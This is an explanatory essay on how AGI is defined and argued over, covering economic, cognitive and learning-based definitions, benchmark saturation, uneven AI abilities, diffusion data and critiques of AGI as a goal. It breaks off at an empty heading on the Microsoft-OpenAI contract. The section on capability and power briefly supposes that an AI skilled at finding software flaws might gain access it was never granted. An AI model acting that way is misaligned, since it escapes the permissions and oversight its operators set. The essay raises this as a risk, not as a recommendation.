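# AGI as a Benchmark Milestone or a Fixed Destination, and the Case for Narrower Measures

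## What AGI has meant and what is in dispute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with abilities as broad as a human's. People who use the term roughly agree on that, but they differ on which abilities count, how well a machine must perform, and which humans it has to match. For years these differences mattered little because no system came near any version of the goal, but they matter now. In September 2026 the science writer George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, observed that by some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. Companies have put the term into mission statements, a commercial contract and a product launch, and forecasters keep publishing dates for AGI. The dispute is over whether AGI is a fixed destination that AI will one day reach, and whether narrower measures would be more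 useful.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term AGI is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper that the physicist Mark Gubrud, of the University of Maryland, wrote for a 1997 conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud argued that self-replicating factories and advanced AI would make an armed peace between rivals unstable. By AGI he meant "AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", able to acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and usable almost anywhere that industry or an army would otherwise need a person. They did not have to be conscious, as long as they could replace people in tasks such as running a mine, flying a plane or planning a battle. He doubted that such machines would ever match the human level exactly, and expected them to evolve "through varied and unexpected forms, bypassing human equivalence".

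A second group later invented the term without knowing of his paper. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities and thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial. Goertzel emailed friends to ask for alternatives, and Shane Legg, later of DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence".

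The editors wanted a term that would contrast with programs that did one thing, such as IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. The existing label "strong AI" implied that such programs were "weak", which Goertzel found an odd thing to call Deep Blue, and philosophers already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines have minds. "General" also recalled the g factor, the general intelligence that IQ tests are supposed to measure. Goertzel admitted that no real intelligence is totally general, but the term only had to distinguish programs like Deep Blue from people, and nobody in 2002 had to classify anything in between.

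### Three kinds of definition

Today's systems fall in between, so the exact wording of a definition matters more. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, lists eight definitions in circulation and calls AGI a family of related concepts. Three kinds of definition matter most here.

Economic definitions of AGI are based on paid work. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most ...", and this wording later acquired a role in the company's contract with Microsoft. Sarma and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify which tasks qualify or how much "most" is. The set of paid tasks also changes over time. In *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading*, the computer scientist Julian Togelius (2025) notes that people once earned a living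 by copying manuscripts and setting type, and that such tasks stop being jobs once machines do them. Taken literally, he argues, the definition implies that civilization has already reached AGI several times. Fixing the list of tasks at a given date would solve this problem, but AGI would then mean something different for each date chosen. Including all future work would make it impossible to test whether a system meets the definition.

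Under a cognitive definition, a machine is AGI if it matches human mental abilities, regardless of what anyone would pay for them. Sarma and colleagues take their version from Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), who set the standard at "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Another definition on the RAND list requires AI to equal the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. A system could match a well-educated adult long before it met that standard.

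The third kind concerns learning. François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The measure accounts for the knowledge built into the system, the practice it has had, and how far the tasks depart from that practice. If two systems start with the same built-in knowledge and get the same amount of practice on unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. Chollet includes these factors because developers can "buy" skill at any single task with enough data or hand-coded knowledge, so a high score alone is weak evidence of how the system would cope with something new. He later built a family of tests on this idea. He also sees general intelligence as a spectrum rather than a yes-or-no property, and considers human intelligence itself specialized.

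The same system can meet one of these definitions and fail another. A system trained on exhaustive records of every office job might outperform people at most paid work but still need a thousand times more practice than a person to learn a new trade. It would pass the charter's test and do badly on Chollet's. Musser found researchers divided in the same way. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates AGI to the first large language models, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, says a truly intelligent system would have read far less than we have and learn much better.

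*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) draws a pessimistic conclusion from cases like this. It classes AGI among what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called "essentially contested concepts". These are terms from politics, art and morality that mix description with appraisal, so competent users go on disagreeing whatever the evidence. The classification seems right, but the conclusion seems too pessimistic, because Agüera y Arcas and Bach could clear up much of their disagreement by stating which standards they are using. They would still disagree about which standard should define AGI, and no experiment will settle that.

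### Destination, milestone or social benchmark

People also disagree about what sort of thing AGI is. Some see it as a fixed destination, a definite state of AI whose arrival someone can date and after which much changes. OpenAI's charter reads this way. The company promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before it does. The charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger, and such odds make sense only for an event with a date. Togelius objects to this picture of time divided into before and after AGI, with different rules for each. He thinks the evidence for it is weak, and that people who believe it should argue for it openly instead of letting the term imply it.

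OpenAI's own language has since loosened. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) uses "AGI" twice without defining it and describes society contending with "each successive level of AI capability". This comes closer to treating AGI as a benchmark milestone, meaning a marker that AI passes along the way, defined by a stated test that a harder one will later replace. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) finds that some organizations explicitly regard AGI as a waypoint, and cites Microsoft's "Humanist Superintelligence" as one alternative goal.

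A social benchmark is a standard set by collective judgment, and it shifts as that judgment shifts. Being able to sign one's name, for example, once counted as literacy but no longer does. The meaning of AGI has shifted in a similar way. According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, the term at first covered any task a human could do, including making coffee or fixing a car. As robotics lagged, most of the field narrowed it to tasks at a computer, and more recently to the economically valuable ones among those. This narrowing made AGI easier to reach, although the standard is better known for becoming harder.

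### The moving goalposts

Chess is the clearest case, because one thinker's forecast and his change of mind are both on record. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no mere chess program would ever beat everyone. He wrote that a program that could do so would have general intelligence, and might decline a game because it would rather talk about poetry (quoted in Davis, *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*). In February 1996, Deep Blue won the opening game of a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. "I used to think chess required thought", Hofstadter told a reporter in a story that The Spokesman-Review carried, but he now realized that it didn't. When Deep Blue won a whole match the following year, McDermott (1997) remarked in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* that many people were rushing to say the machine was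 not actually intelligent.

This recurring pattern is called the AI effect. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* traces it from chess through image recognition and the board game Go to professional exams. The pattern extended even to the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges text with a hidden human and a hidden machine and tries to tell them apart. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 decisively passed the test in 2025, but the achievement received little news coverage.

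Hofstadter has argued that people redefine intelligence out of vanity, to keep something for themselves. Chollet thinks the critics were right to change their standard, though they had misread the original evidence. People can become good at chess only by using a general capacity to learn, so their skill is a sign of intelligence. A program can reach the same skill in another way, in which case the skill is not evidence of intelligence. On Chollet's account, no single task could ever have shown that a machine was intelligent.

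Chollet's account fits the Hofstadter case better. Hofstadter predicted what chess would require and dropped the prediction when it failed, which is the right response to evidence. But anyone who dislikes a result can use the same defense. The claim to be correcting a mistake is much more credible from a critic who says beforehand what would count as success, and sticks to it, than from one who finds a flaw in the test only after a machine has passed. The incentives have also changed. Musser notes that the field used to redraw the boundary between machines and humans to keep them apart, whereas the leading AI companies now try to erase it.

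Modern tests also stop being useful when they saturate, meaning that top scores are so high that the test no longer separates systems. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) introduced Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, because models were already scoring above 90% on popular older tests. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. The makers of SimpleBench, a set of everyday reasoning questions, promoted it as a test on which ordinary people beat the best models, but they have now struck through the words "Still Surpasses" in the headline on its web page. The human score, 83.7%, came from nine people.

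Making a test harder does not fix the other weakness, poor construct validity. Construct validity is how well a test measures the thing it is named after, and it can be poor even when a test is new and all scores are still low. Mathematics makes up 41% of Humanity's Last Exam, and The Conversation's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) warns that the results are almost no help in choosing a model for someone who works in customer service or project management.

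### Jaggedness and the four dates

All these difficulties are greater because AI improves unevenly. This unevenness is called jaggedness: AI is far above human level at some tasks and below it at others that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) lists recent gains by language models, including a gold-medal performance at the world finals of a programming contest, AI-assisted and formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem in the mathematics of fluids, and a formalization in the proof checker Lean of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. It contrasts these with 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

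Kelly and colleagues at Google tested 18 models. The best five got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When the researchers required consistency across repeated runs and close variants of the same question, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The team kept only seed questions that at least one of five models had got wrong during design, so the score doesn't estimate how often AI fails at easy tasks in general. The results do show that some of these models still miscount mugs, and that testing each question only once misses much of the problem.

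Human abilities are uneven too. Chollet points out that people are good at finding a short route between points on a map but surprisingly bad at finding the longest one. AI looks uneven partly because we measure it against human abilities. But most definitions of AGI make the same comparison, so the unevenness directly affects when AI would meet them.

Suppose an AI is scored on ten abilities, with human level at 100 on each. Its scores start at 50, 55, 60 and so on up to 95, and each rises 10 points a year.

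| Rule for reaching human level | Starting score that decides | Years to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The best ability gets there | 95 | 0.5 |
| The average gets there | 72.5 | 2.75 |
| Eight of the ten get there | 60 | 4 |
| All ten get there | 50 | 5 |

One system improving at a known, steady rate therefore has four arrival dates, and four forecasters who agreed on every fact about it could still publish years that far apart. The average is the most misleading of the rules because abilities above human level offset those below it. After 2.75 years, the strongest ability is at 122.5, the weakest is at 77.5, and only five of the ten have reached human level. If the scorer caps every ability at 100, the average reaches 100 only when the last ability does, in year five.

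The gap between the first and last dates is the spread of the scores divided by the speed of progress. Here, that is 45 points divided by 10 points a year, or four and a half years. Doubling the speed would halve the gap. The example makes the generous assumption that every ability improves at the same pace. If the weakest ability stalled, the last date would be delayed indefinitely, while the first wouldn't change. "All ten" would still be a clear definition, but nobody could say what year it would be met.

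### Five questions for any definition

Much of the confusion about AGI clears up once a speaker answers five questions, which apply equally to any measure proposed in its place. What does it measure? Who decides whether a system has passed? Can anyone check that decision at the time, or only years later? What are the consequences of passing? What happens to the measure after systems have surpassed it?

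In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a rival and help it if the rival is likely to build AGI soon. The charter leaves the specifics to case-by-case agreements, so the parties themselves would decide them. Nobody could verify a two-year forecast at the time they had to act on it, yet the consequence would be very large, because a leading company would drop its own effort. The charter doesn't cover what would happen to the definition of AGI after that. This omission is reasonable if AGI is a fixed destination, but otherwise it is a serious gap.

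## The arguments for giving up AGI as a destination, and the replies

In a May 2025 essay, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AGI is not a milestone, by which they mean a point at which AI systems or their effects on the world change abruptly. They are therefore rejecting AGI as a fixed destination. They deny that people could tell when AGI was near and that a great deal depends on reaching it. OpenAI's promise to help a rival that is close to AGI makes sense only if both are true. Most of their objections would not apply to a benchmark milestone with a stated test and a harder successor.

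### The contrast with the atomic bomb

People who want their country to race for AGI often invoke the Manhattan Project. Narayanan and Kapoor think AGI lacks the two features that made the bomb a sensible goal. Nobody could doubt that the bomb had worked, and it had immediate effects, first on the war and then on world politics.

They argue that reaching AGI would not be obvious to all observers, as an explosion is, because no level of ability has special significance. OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025, could search the web and use other tools while it reasoned. Some well-known commentators called it a kind of AGI, while others saw a marginal improvement.

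AGI would also not have immediate effects. A technology changes the economy through diffusion, its spread through firms and institutions after its invention. Companies have to turn a model into products, train people to use them and reorganize the work, and governments have to change rules written for older methods. This took decades for electricity and computing. Narayanan (2026) uses electric factories as his model in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference. Factory owners gained little by simply replacing the steam boiler with an electric generator. It took about 40 years to work out that electricity could power machines anywhere in a factory, so the layout could follow the assembly line. That change required new ways of training and hiring workers, and new labor laws.

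If this is right, a company's announcement that it has built AGI gives nobody else a reason to act. Narayanan and Kapoor apply the point to the rivalry between the United States and China. A few months' lead in building models is worth little if the benefits arrive over decades, and they expect the country that puts AI to better use to gain more than the one that invents it first.

They argue that people who fear catastrophe at the moment of AGI confuse capability with power. Capability is how well a system solves specified tasks, while power is its ability to change its surroundings, which depends on what people allow it to do. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, describes "powerful AI" partly by capabilities, such as proving unsolved theorems, and partly by permissions, such as ordering materials and directing experiments. A company could build a system with those capabilities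 without giving it those permissions.

This is the weakest of their premises, because some capabilities are ways of getting power. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software within weeks. A system with that skill might gain access it was never granted. Withholding power then requires security that the system itself can't break, and how hard that is depends on how capable the system is.

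Their last argument is that every way of defining AGI fails. Some definitions refer to impact on the world, such as outperforming people at most paid work. But whether AI outperforms medical researchers depends partly on whether we let it run large experiments on patients, which we shouldn't. Lab tests can't settle that, and once the economic effects are clear, it is too late for the definition to give any warning. Other definitions refer to what goes on inside a system, such as whether it truly understands causes. Researchers can't observe that well enough to judge, so they test for behavior that is supposed to require it, but systems repeatedly turn out to be able to produce that behavior without it, as with the Turing test. AI is also likely to transform much of the economy before it resembles a human mind in every respect. The remaining definitions refer to performance on benchmarks,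 which anyone can check, but developers then train for the benchmarks and the scores stop reflecting how useful a system is.

All three criticisms are fair if a definition is meant to help people predict a system's effects on the world from its properties. Someone with a different purpose can disregard at least one of them. For example, an economic historian in 2060 could easily use the impact definition, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves allow that people could recognize AGI in retrospect.

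### Could AI research automate itself?

The most serious opponents of giving up AGI as a destination can accept nearly all of these arguments and still expect abrupt change. If AI takes over the work of AI researchers, each generation of systems could speed up the building of the next, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Slow diffusion would not prevent this, because a single company could do it internally without waiting for hospitals, courts or factories to reorganize. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicted that within a year or two each leading lab's effective workforce, counting AI systems, would grow from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands.

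Anthropic has published the most detailed evidence that this is under way. Before February 2025, its Claude models wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code the company added to its codebase. By May 2026, they wrote more than 80%. In a recurring test, Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible. The average result rose from about three times the starting speed in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code run four times as fast.

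Anthropic also had a team of Claude agents work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

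Anthropic says AI is still much worse than people at choosing what to work on. But the company argues that AI research rarely advances through flashes of insight. Most progress, it says, comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude is already good at.

How much AI can speed up work depends on the share left to humans, because that share would take as long as before even if AI did the rest instantly. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's job, and removing a third makes the engineer at most 1.5 times as fast. Anthropic imagines people keeping only the single-digit percentage of research that consists of setting directions. If that were 9%, the limit would be about 11 times. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people in its research teams, and the median estimate was that they produced about four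 times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the real gain was somewhat lower, but even a twofold gain would exceed Narayanan's limit of 1.5, which suggests that AI was already doing more there than writing and debugging code. These limits also assume enough computing power, and the gain will be smaller if experiments have to wait for chips.

In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that they could be wrong about recursive self-improvement, that it might produce some discontinuities in AI's effects even if wider diffusion stayed slow, and that the world should have early warning systems for it. But they added that definitions of AGI don't capture it, because a system could meet such a definition and still be far from improving itself, or be close to improving itself without meeting the definition.

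By July 2026 Narayanan was presenting their whole framework as correct "unless and until" such a discontinuity comes. He now distinguishes recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and says none of them implies another. A lab might automate its research and still have to wait 10 to 15 years for a new drug's clinical trials. He also expects self-improvement to work best where a computer can check the result, as with speed and efficiency, and he thinks AI is nowhere near making the surprising connections behind great scientific discoveries. Mathematical results in the following months, including the progress on Navier–Stokes that Kelly and colleagues list, have made that last claim harder to defend, although computers can check proofs too.

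He is right that the four can arrive at different times, but that doesn't mean they are unconnected. Faster AI research would probably bring the other three closer, even if trials and regulation kept them years behind. The reply establishes that AI might have a real turning point, and that the event to watch for would be automated AI research. People who have been saying "AGI" to mean automated AI research could use that term instead.

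### What the adoption figures can settle

The claim about diffusion is one that people can already check against evidence. How widespread AI looks depends heavily on what a survey counts. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, compared three American surveys from late 2025:

| What the survey counts | Share |
|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 18% |
| Workers who use generative AI for their jobs | 41% |
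| Workers who use it for their jobs daily | 12% |
| Workers whose employer has adopted AI | 78% |

The figures are compatible because large firms adopt AI more often and employ a disproportionate share of workers, so counting workers gives a higher adoption rate than counting firms. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms but provide only 27% of jobs, while those with 250 or more make up under 1% of firms and provide 56% of jobs.

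AI use has grown quickly since. The Census Bureau's survey found that 17.3% of firms used AI in November 2025 and 24.6% in early October 2026, according to the tracker in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) had found no significant growth among firms with fewer than 20 employees as of May. By October, more than a fifth of those small firms and about 41% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, according to a chart by the programmer Simon Willison in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026).

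Most firms that have adopted AI have not reorganized to use it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57% of adopters used AI in three or fewer business functions. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reported from the Census Bureau's supplementary questions that 64% of adopters had changed nothing about the business in order to use AI, and only 15% had built new ways of working. Of all firms, 95.7% reported that AI had no effect on their total employment over the previous six months, and the rest split about evenly between increases and decreases. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, and nine in ten said that AI had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firms over three years.

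The tools have spread much faster than electric motors did, and the slow part is the one that Narayanan and Kapoor said would be slow. This is decent support for their view but weaker support for the word "decades", because the early years of a fast transformation would look much the same. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) report in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* that generative AI saved 1.6% of American working hours in early 2025 and 2.2% a year later. The share will take more than 14 years to reach 10% if it keeps rising by half a percentage point a year, but about five if it keeps growing by a third each year. Two data points aren't enough to know which to expect. Tabarrok also found that, among the few firms where AI had taken over employees' tasks, the share saying it had taken over "a large number" rose from 2.4% to 7.1% in two years.

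These surveys have little bearing on the reply about automated research. In little over a year, Anthropic went from writing almost all its code by hand to writing less than a fifth of it that way. Anthropic is hardly typical, since it makes the tool and employs people who love it, but the reply depends on only a handful of such companies.

### Vagueness from far away and close up

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to AGI as a destination even if everyone agreed on a definition. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, objects because of the definitions. Toner's *The term "AGI" is almost useless at this point* (2026) calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas with no single point at the center. This vagueness did no harm while AI was far from all of those ideas. In the early 2000s, when programs could read zip codes or filter spam and do nothing else, "AGI" pointed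 in a clear direction, and nobody needed to know exactly what the term covered.

As AI has advanced, its abilities have been so uneven that systems have satisfied some definitions of AGI while falling far short of others. Toner imagines three people discussing AGI. One means o3 with its tools, another means AI that could run civilization without humans, and the third means a machine that works just like a human brain, consciousness included. Because they believe they are talking about the same thing, the term does more harm than having no term at all. She thinks it stopped being useful as early as 2022, when ChatGPT was plainly general in some sense but below human level in most.

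She finds that people use "AGI" for two purposes. Some want to predict that life will be very different after a certain point. She suggests that they say why that point matters and name it: fully automated AI research, AI as adaptable as a person, AI that no longer needs humans to supply its energy and chips, or AI with moral status. Others only want to say that AI still has a long way to go. For them she suggests "far more capable than what we have today", or "superintelligence", which she admits is just as fuzzy but still far enough off to point toward.

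That last suggestion has held up poorly. Willison discovered that since October 19, 2026, the Census Bureau's survey has asked firms whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The change follows an executive order, and the bureau's examples include virtual SI agents for customer service. A term for something far off is less open to honest confusion, but a government can still apply it to a chatbot.

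In June 2026, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving made a comparison that supports the opposite view. He likened approaching AGI to driving to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. The Bay Area is a real place with vague edges, so you would expect growing ambiguity about whether you have arrived as you get close.

Passengers travelling from Los Angeles to the Bay Area would all agree for the first few hours that they hadn't arrived. Near Gilroy, one might say they had, another might wait for San Jose, and a third might not count anything before the Golden Gate Bridge. Their disagreement wouldn't mean that the Bay Area doesn't exist, or that they had made no progress.

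A concept can have meaning without a sharp boundary. Removing one grain from a heap of sand still leaves a heap, and no particular grain marks the point where it stops being one, but a truckload of sand is a heap and three grains are not. Philosophers sometimes handle such words with a method called supervaluation, which counts a sentence as true if it is true under every reasonable way of making the word precise, false if it is false under all of them, and neither if the results differ. "Deep Blue was AGI" is false under every reasonable definition, while "AGI exists today" is true under some and false under others, so it counts as neither. If a forecaster leaves the term undefined, "AGI will exist by 2035" counts as true only if AI meets even the most demanding reasonable definition by then.

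Toner accepts that fuzzy concepts can be useful, and gives love, life, justice and freedom as examples. Her objection is that "AGI" covers several different standards. A heap of sand varies mainly in size, but AGI varies in the range of tasks, the level of performance, the ability to learn and, for some people, the presence of consciousness. A system can improve greatly on one of these without improving on another.

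The drive also stops being a good analogy here. A car heading north reaches Gilroy, then San Jose, then the bridge, all within a couple of hours. AI could meet the definitions of AGI in almost any order, years apart, and might never meet some of them. This difference matters less if progress is fast, because the first and last definitions would be met closer together. If AI meets all of them within two years, Irving's picture will be about right, and arguments over the exact boundary will look petty afterward. If it takes twenty, people will spend much of their careers in a period when "AGI" means different things to different colleagues, and Toner's advice will be more useful.

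Toner and Irving both attribute the confusion about AGI to how close AI has come to it, and neither takes the term's vagueness as proof that AGI is nothing. Their comparisons suggest the same practical rule, that a broad name is enough from far away but you need a more specific one up close. A traveler leaving Los Angeles can give "the Bay Area" as a destination, but needs an address after arriving there. Narayanan, who credits Toner with a similar point, uses the example of a ship on its way to Hawaii. Explorers can use one name for the whole group of islands until they are near enough to have to choose one.

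### One goal for a whole field

Treating AGI as a goal can also do harm, whether or not the term is a good description. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025), a position paper at a leading machine learning conference, describes six "traps" that make it harder to choose good goals. All six exist elsewhere in AI research, but the paper argues that talk of AGI makes each of them worse.

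| Trap | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | A shared term hides disagreement about the goal |
| Supercharging bad science | Vague concepts lead to claims that no experiment could refute |
| Presuming value-neutrality | Researchers present a political or ethical choice as a technical one |
| Goal lottery | Money, fashion or luck selects a goal that lacks merit of its own |
| Generality debt | The promise of a general tool becomes an excuse to postpone hard decisions |
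| Normalized exclusion | Affected communities and other disciplines have no say in the goals |

The trap about bad science depends on the difference between confirmatory research, which tests a hypothesis stated beforehand, and exploratory research, which looks for something interesting. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that much work in machine learning is exploratory but is presented as confirmatory. A goal as loose as AGI makes this easier, because researchers can afterward present almost any new result as the progress they had been looking for.

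"Generality debt" is a play on technical debt, programmers' term for shortcuts that take more work to fix later. The paper lists eight things that "general" can mean in machine learning, among them handling many tasks, handling unfamiliar data and accepting many kinds of input. These require different designs and tests, but a lab that promises generality can put off choosing between them. The promise also complicates safety testing, because engineers normally test a product under its standard operating conditions, and a system meant for every environment has no standard conditions.

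The paper's first example of the goal lottery is the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, which reduces scientific and social questions to economic value. In a later example, AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades, for reasons that turned out to be wrong. Neural networks are now the basis of all leading AI systems. During those decades, the industry invested in expert systems, programs that follow rules written by specialists. The field would have lost less time if it had pursued a wider range of approaches.

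Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state goals in highly specific terms, pursue many goals by many routes, and let more communities and disciplines help choose the goals. For instance, they suggest dividing computing power, most of which now goes to AGI, more evenly among different approaches. They accept that a problem like climate change may call for a unifying goal, but they don't think a research field should start by assuming that it needs one.

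A defender of AGI as a goal can argue that it helps coordinate research. People who work on vision, language and robotics have little reason to read each other's papers if each group has only its own target. A common goal gives them a reason to do so, and to prefer methods that work across fields. This preference has produced results. In the 1970s, one program diagnosed bacterial infections and another translated text, and neither could do the other's task. A single language model now does some of both. If researchers in 2015 had funded only precisely specified applications, they might have ended up with better versions of the separate programs instead.

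Some of the traps also look more like habits of the field than effects of pursuing AGI, since researchers chase top benchmark scores in machine translation too. The paper gives examples of bad practice in work on AGI, but it doesn't compare research that aims at AGI with research that doesn't. Its claim that pursuing AGI makes bad practice worse is therefore plausible but unproven.

The paper anticipates a milder version of this reply, which is to keep AGI as the goal but define it better. It answers that a single grand vision conflicts with having many specific goals, and that the word now carries so much hype that careful researchers can't control how others use it. Only the second part is convincing. Medicine has health as its broad aim and thousands of specific aims beneath it, and they don't conflict. The paper's own unifying goal, "supporting and benefiting human beings", is much vaguer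 than AGI and wouldn't help a researcher decide which experiment to run next. But the success of general methods doesn't justify AGI as a goal either. A researcher can try to build a model that handles more kinds of task than the last one without having any view about reaching human level, and neural network research continued through the decades when it was out of favour because a few people ignored the rest of the field's goals.

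### The case that AGI is already here

Some researchers accept AGI as a sound concept but think it already exists. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (October 2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared the language models of that time to ENIAC, a computer from 1945. ENIAC was slow, unreliable and short of memory, but its operators could program it to do any kind of calculation, and historians now regard it as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Later machines were better but no more general. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that people will likewise regard the models of 2023 as the first AGI, even though they invented citations and made mistakes in simple arithmetic.

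Agüera y Arcas and Norvig base their argument on a difference in kind between narrow and general systems. A narrow system does the tasks its engineers had in mind, and much of the work of building one is collecting labeled examples for those tasks. Through in-context learning, a general model can take on a task that nobody planned for and that was not in its training data, given a description or a few examples in the prompt. They add that the models are general in topics, languages and types of input. They treat how well a model does each thing as a separate question, and would record the results on a scorecard with many dimensions.

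They attribute the resistance to four causes: reasonable doubts about tests, loyalty to rival theories of AI, a wish to keep humans special, and worry about the economic consequences. For the rival theories, they usefully ask whether a critic is making a rule or a prediction. They see no reason to accept a rule about how AGI must be built, such as that a real AGI must manipulate symbols, whatever it can do. But if a critic predicts that a system without symbols will fail, a good test can refute that. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, one of the critics they had in mind, answered within days in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023). He placed their claim in a long line of premature announcements going back to the 1960s, when the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky apparently thought that computer vision would take a summer.

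Four professors at the University of California San Diego, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, published a second version of the case in *Nature* in early 2026. According to Erika Johnson's article for the university, they begin by removing requirements that no individual person meets, such as perfection or mastery of every subject. They also don't require a humanlike design or a body that moves, since nobody thought less of Stephen Hawking's mind because he communicated through text and synthesized speech. They do require breadth across several domains and depth within them.

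The four then consider evidence of increasing strength, much as we do when judging a person. The lowest tier is adequate conversation, which they count as achieved. In the Turing test that GPT-4.5 passed in 2025, judges took it for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans. The next tier requires gold medals at olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and they think language models have reached this too. The models they considered fell short only of the top tier, revolutionary scientific discoveries, which almost all people fail to reach as well. Chen concludes that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too."

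The appeal to fairness is persuasive, since people would also fail many of the demands they make of AGI, such as never inventing a fact. But as with chess, the problem is inferring the underlying capacity from results. Abilities are much less correlated in language models than in people, so an olympiad medal is good evidence about olympiad problems but weaker evidence about other tasks, such as counting mugs in a photograph. The philosophical blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that human-level intelligence is a "complicated grab bag of abilities" that the *Nature* comment treats as one thing. It concludes that AI has reached that level in one sense but not in another, and that the answer is complicated.

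If AGI came in 2023, or even 2025, as the "already here" view holds, it came without the upheaval that the word had led people to expect, and most firms noticed no change in employment. Supporters of the view rarely stress this, but it means that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that crossing the line changes little by itself. Narayanan, in turn, accepts that AGI is already here if the term means AI with the potential to transform the economy, because the remaining obstacles are reliability, integration and regulation, which will take decades to work through even if the models stop improving.

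### AGI as a sales term

Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, reject the idea that AGI is something that could have arrived. In their 2023 podcast episode *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, they read through the ENIAC article and called it a maze of hype and moving goalposts. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) argue that the term has no precise meaning and that the definitions on offer mostly suit the business arrangements of whoever offers them. They say the term is used to inspire awe, as "AI" was before marketing departments overused it.

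They describe two effects of talking about AGI. First, it makes a program that is good at predicting words seem able to take on social and scientific problems far outside its competence. Their examples include a former Google chief who said not to worry about AI's carbon emissions because AGI would solve climate change. Second, talk of AGI serves as "a cover for abandoning the current social contract", because the promise of abundance within a few years is used to argue that public money should go to data centers and regulation should wait. They point to Stargate, the huge investment in AI infrastructure announced at the White House in January 2025, and to a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the House of Representatives had just passed.

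The first of these charges has weakened since they made it. A program that could only predict plausible words would not have closed 97% of the gap on a research problem that two specialists had worked on for a week. The second charge doesn't depend on how good the programs are. People can make false promises about a real technology, and a term that inspires awe and has no agreed test is well suited to that. But a word can be useful to salespeople and still mean something. Drug companies profit from the word "cure", and we insist that someone other than the company decide whether a drug is one.

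That is the part of Hanna and Bender's case that Toner or Narayanan could accept while still viewing AI as a transformative technology. It matters most when payments depend on the definition of AGI and the company that would benefit has helped write it.

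## The AGI clause in the Microsoft and OpenAI contract

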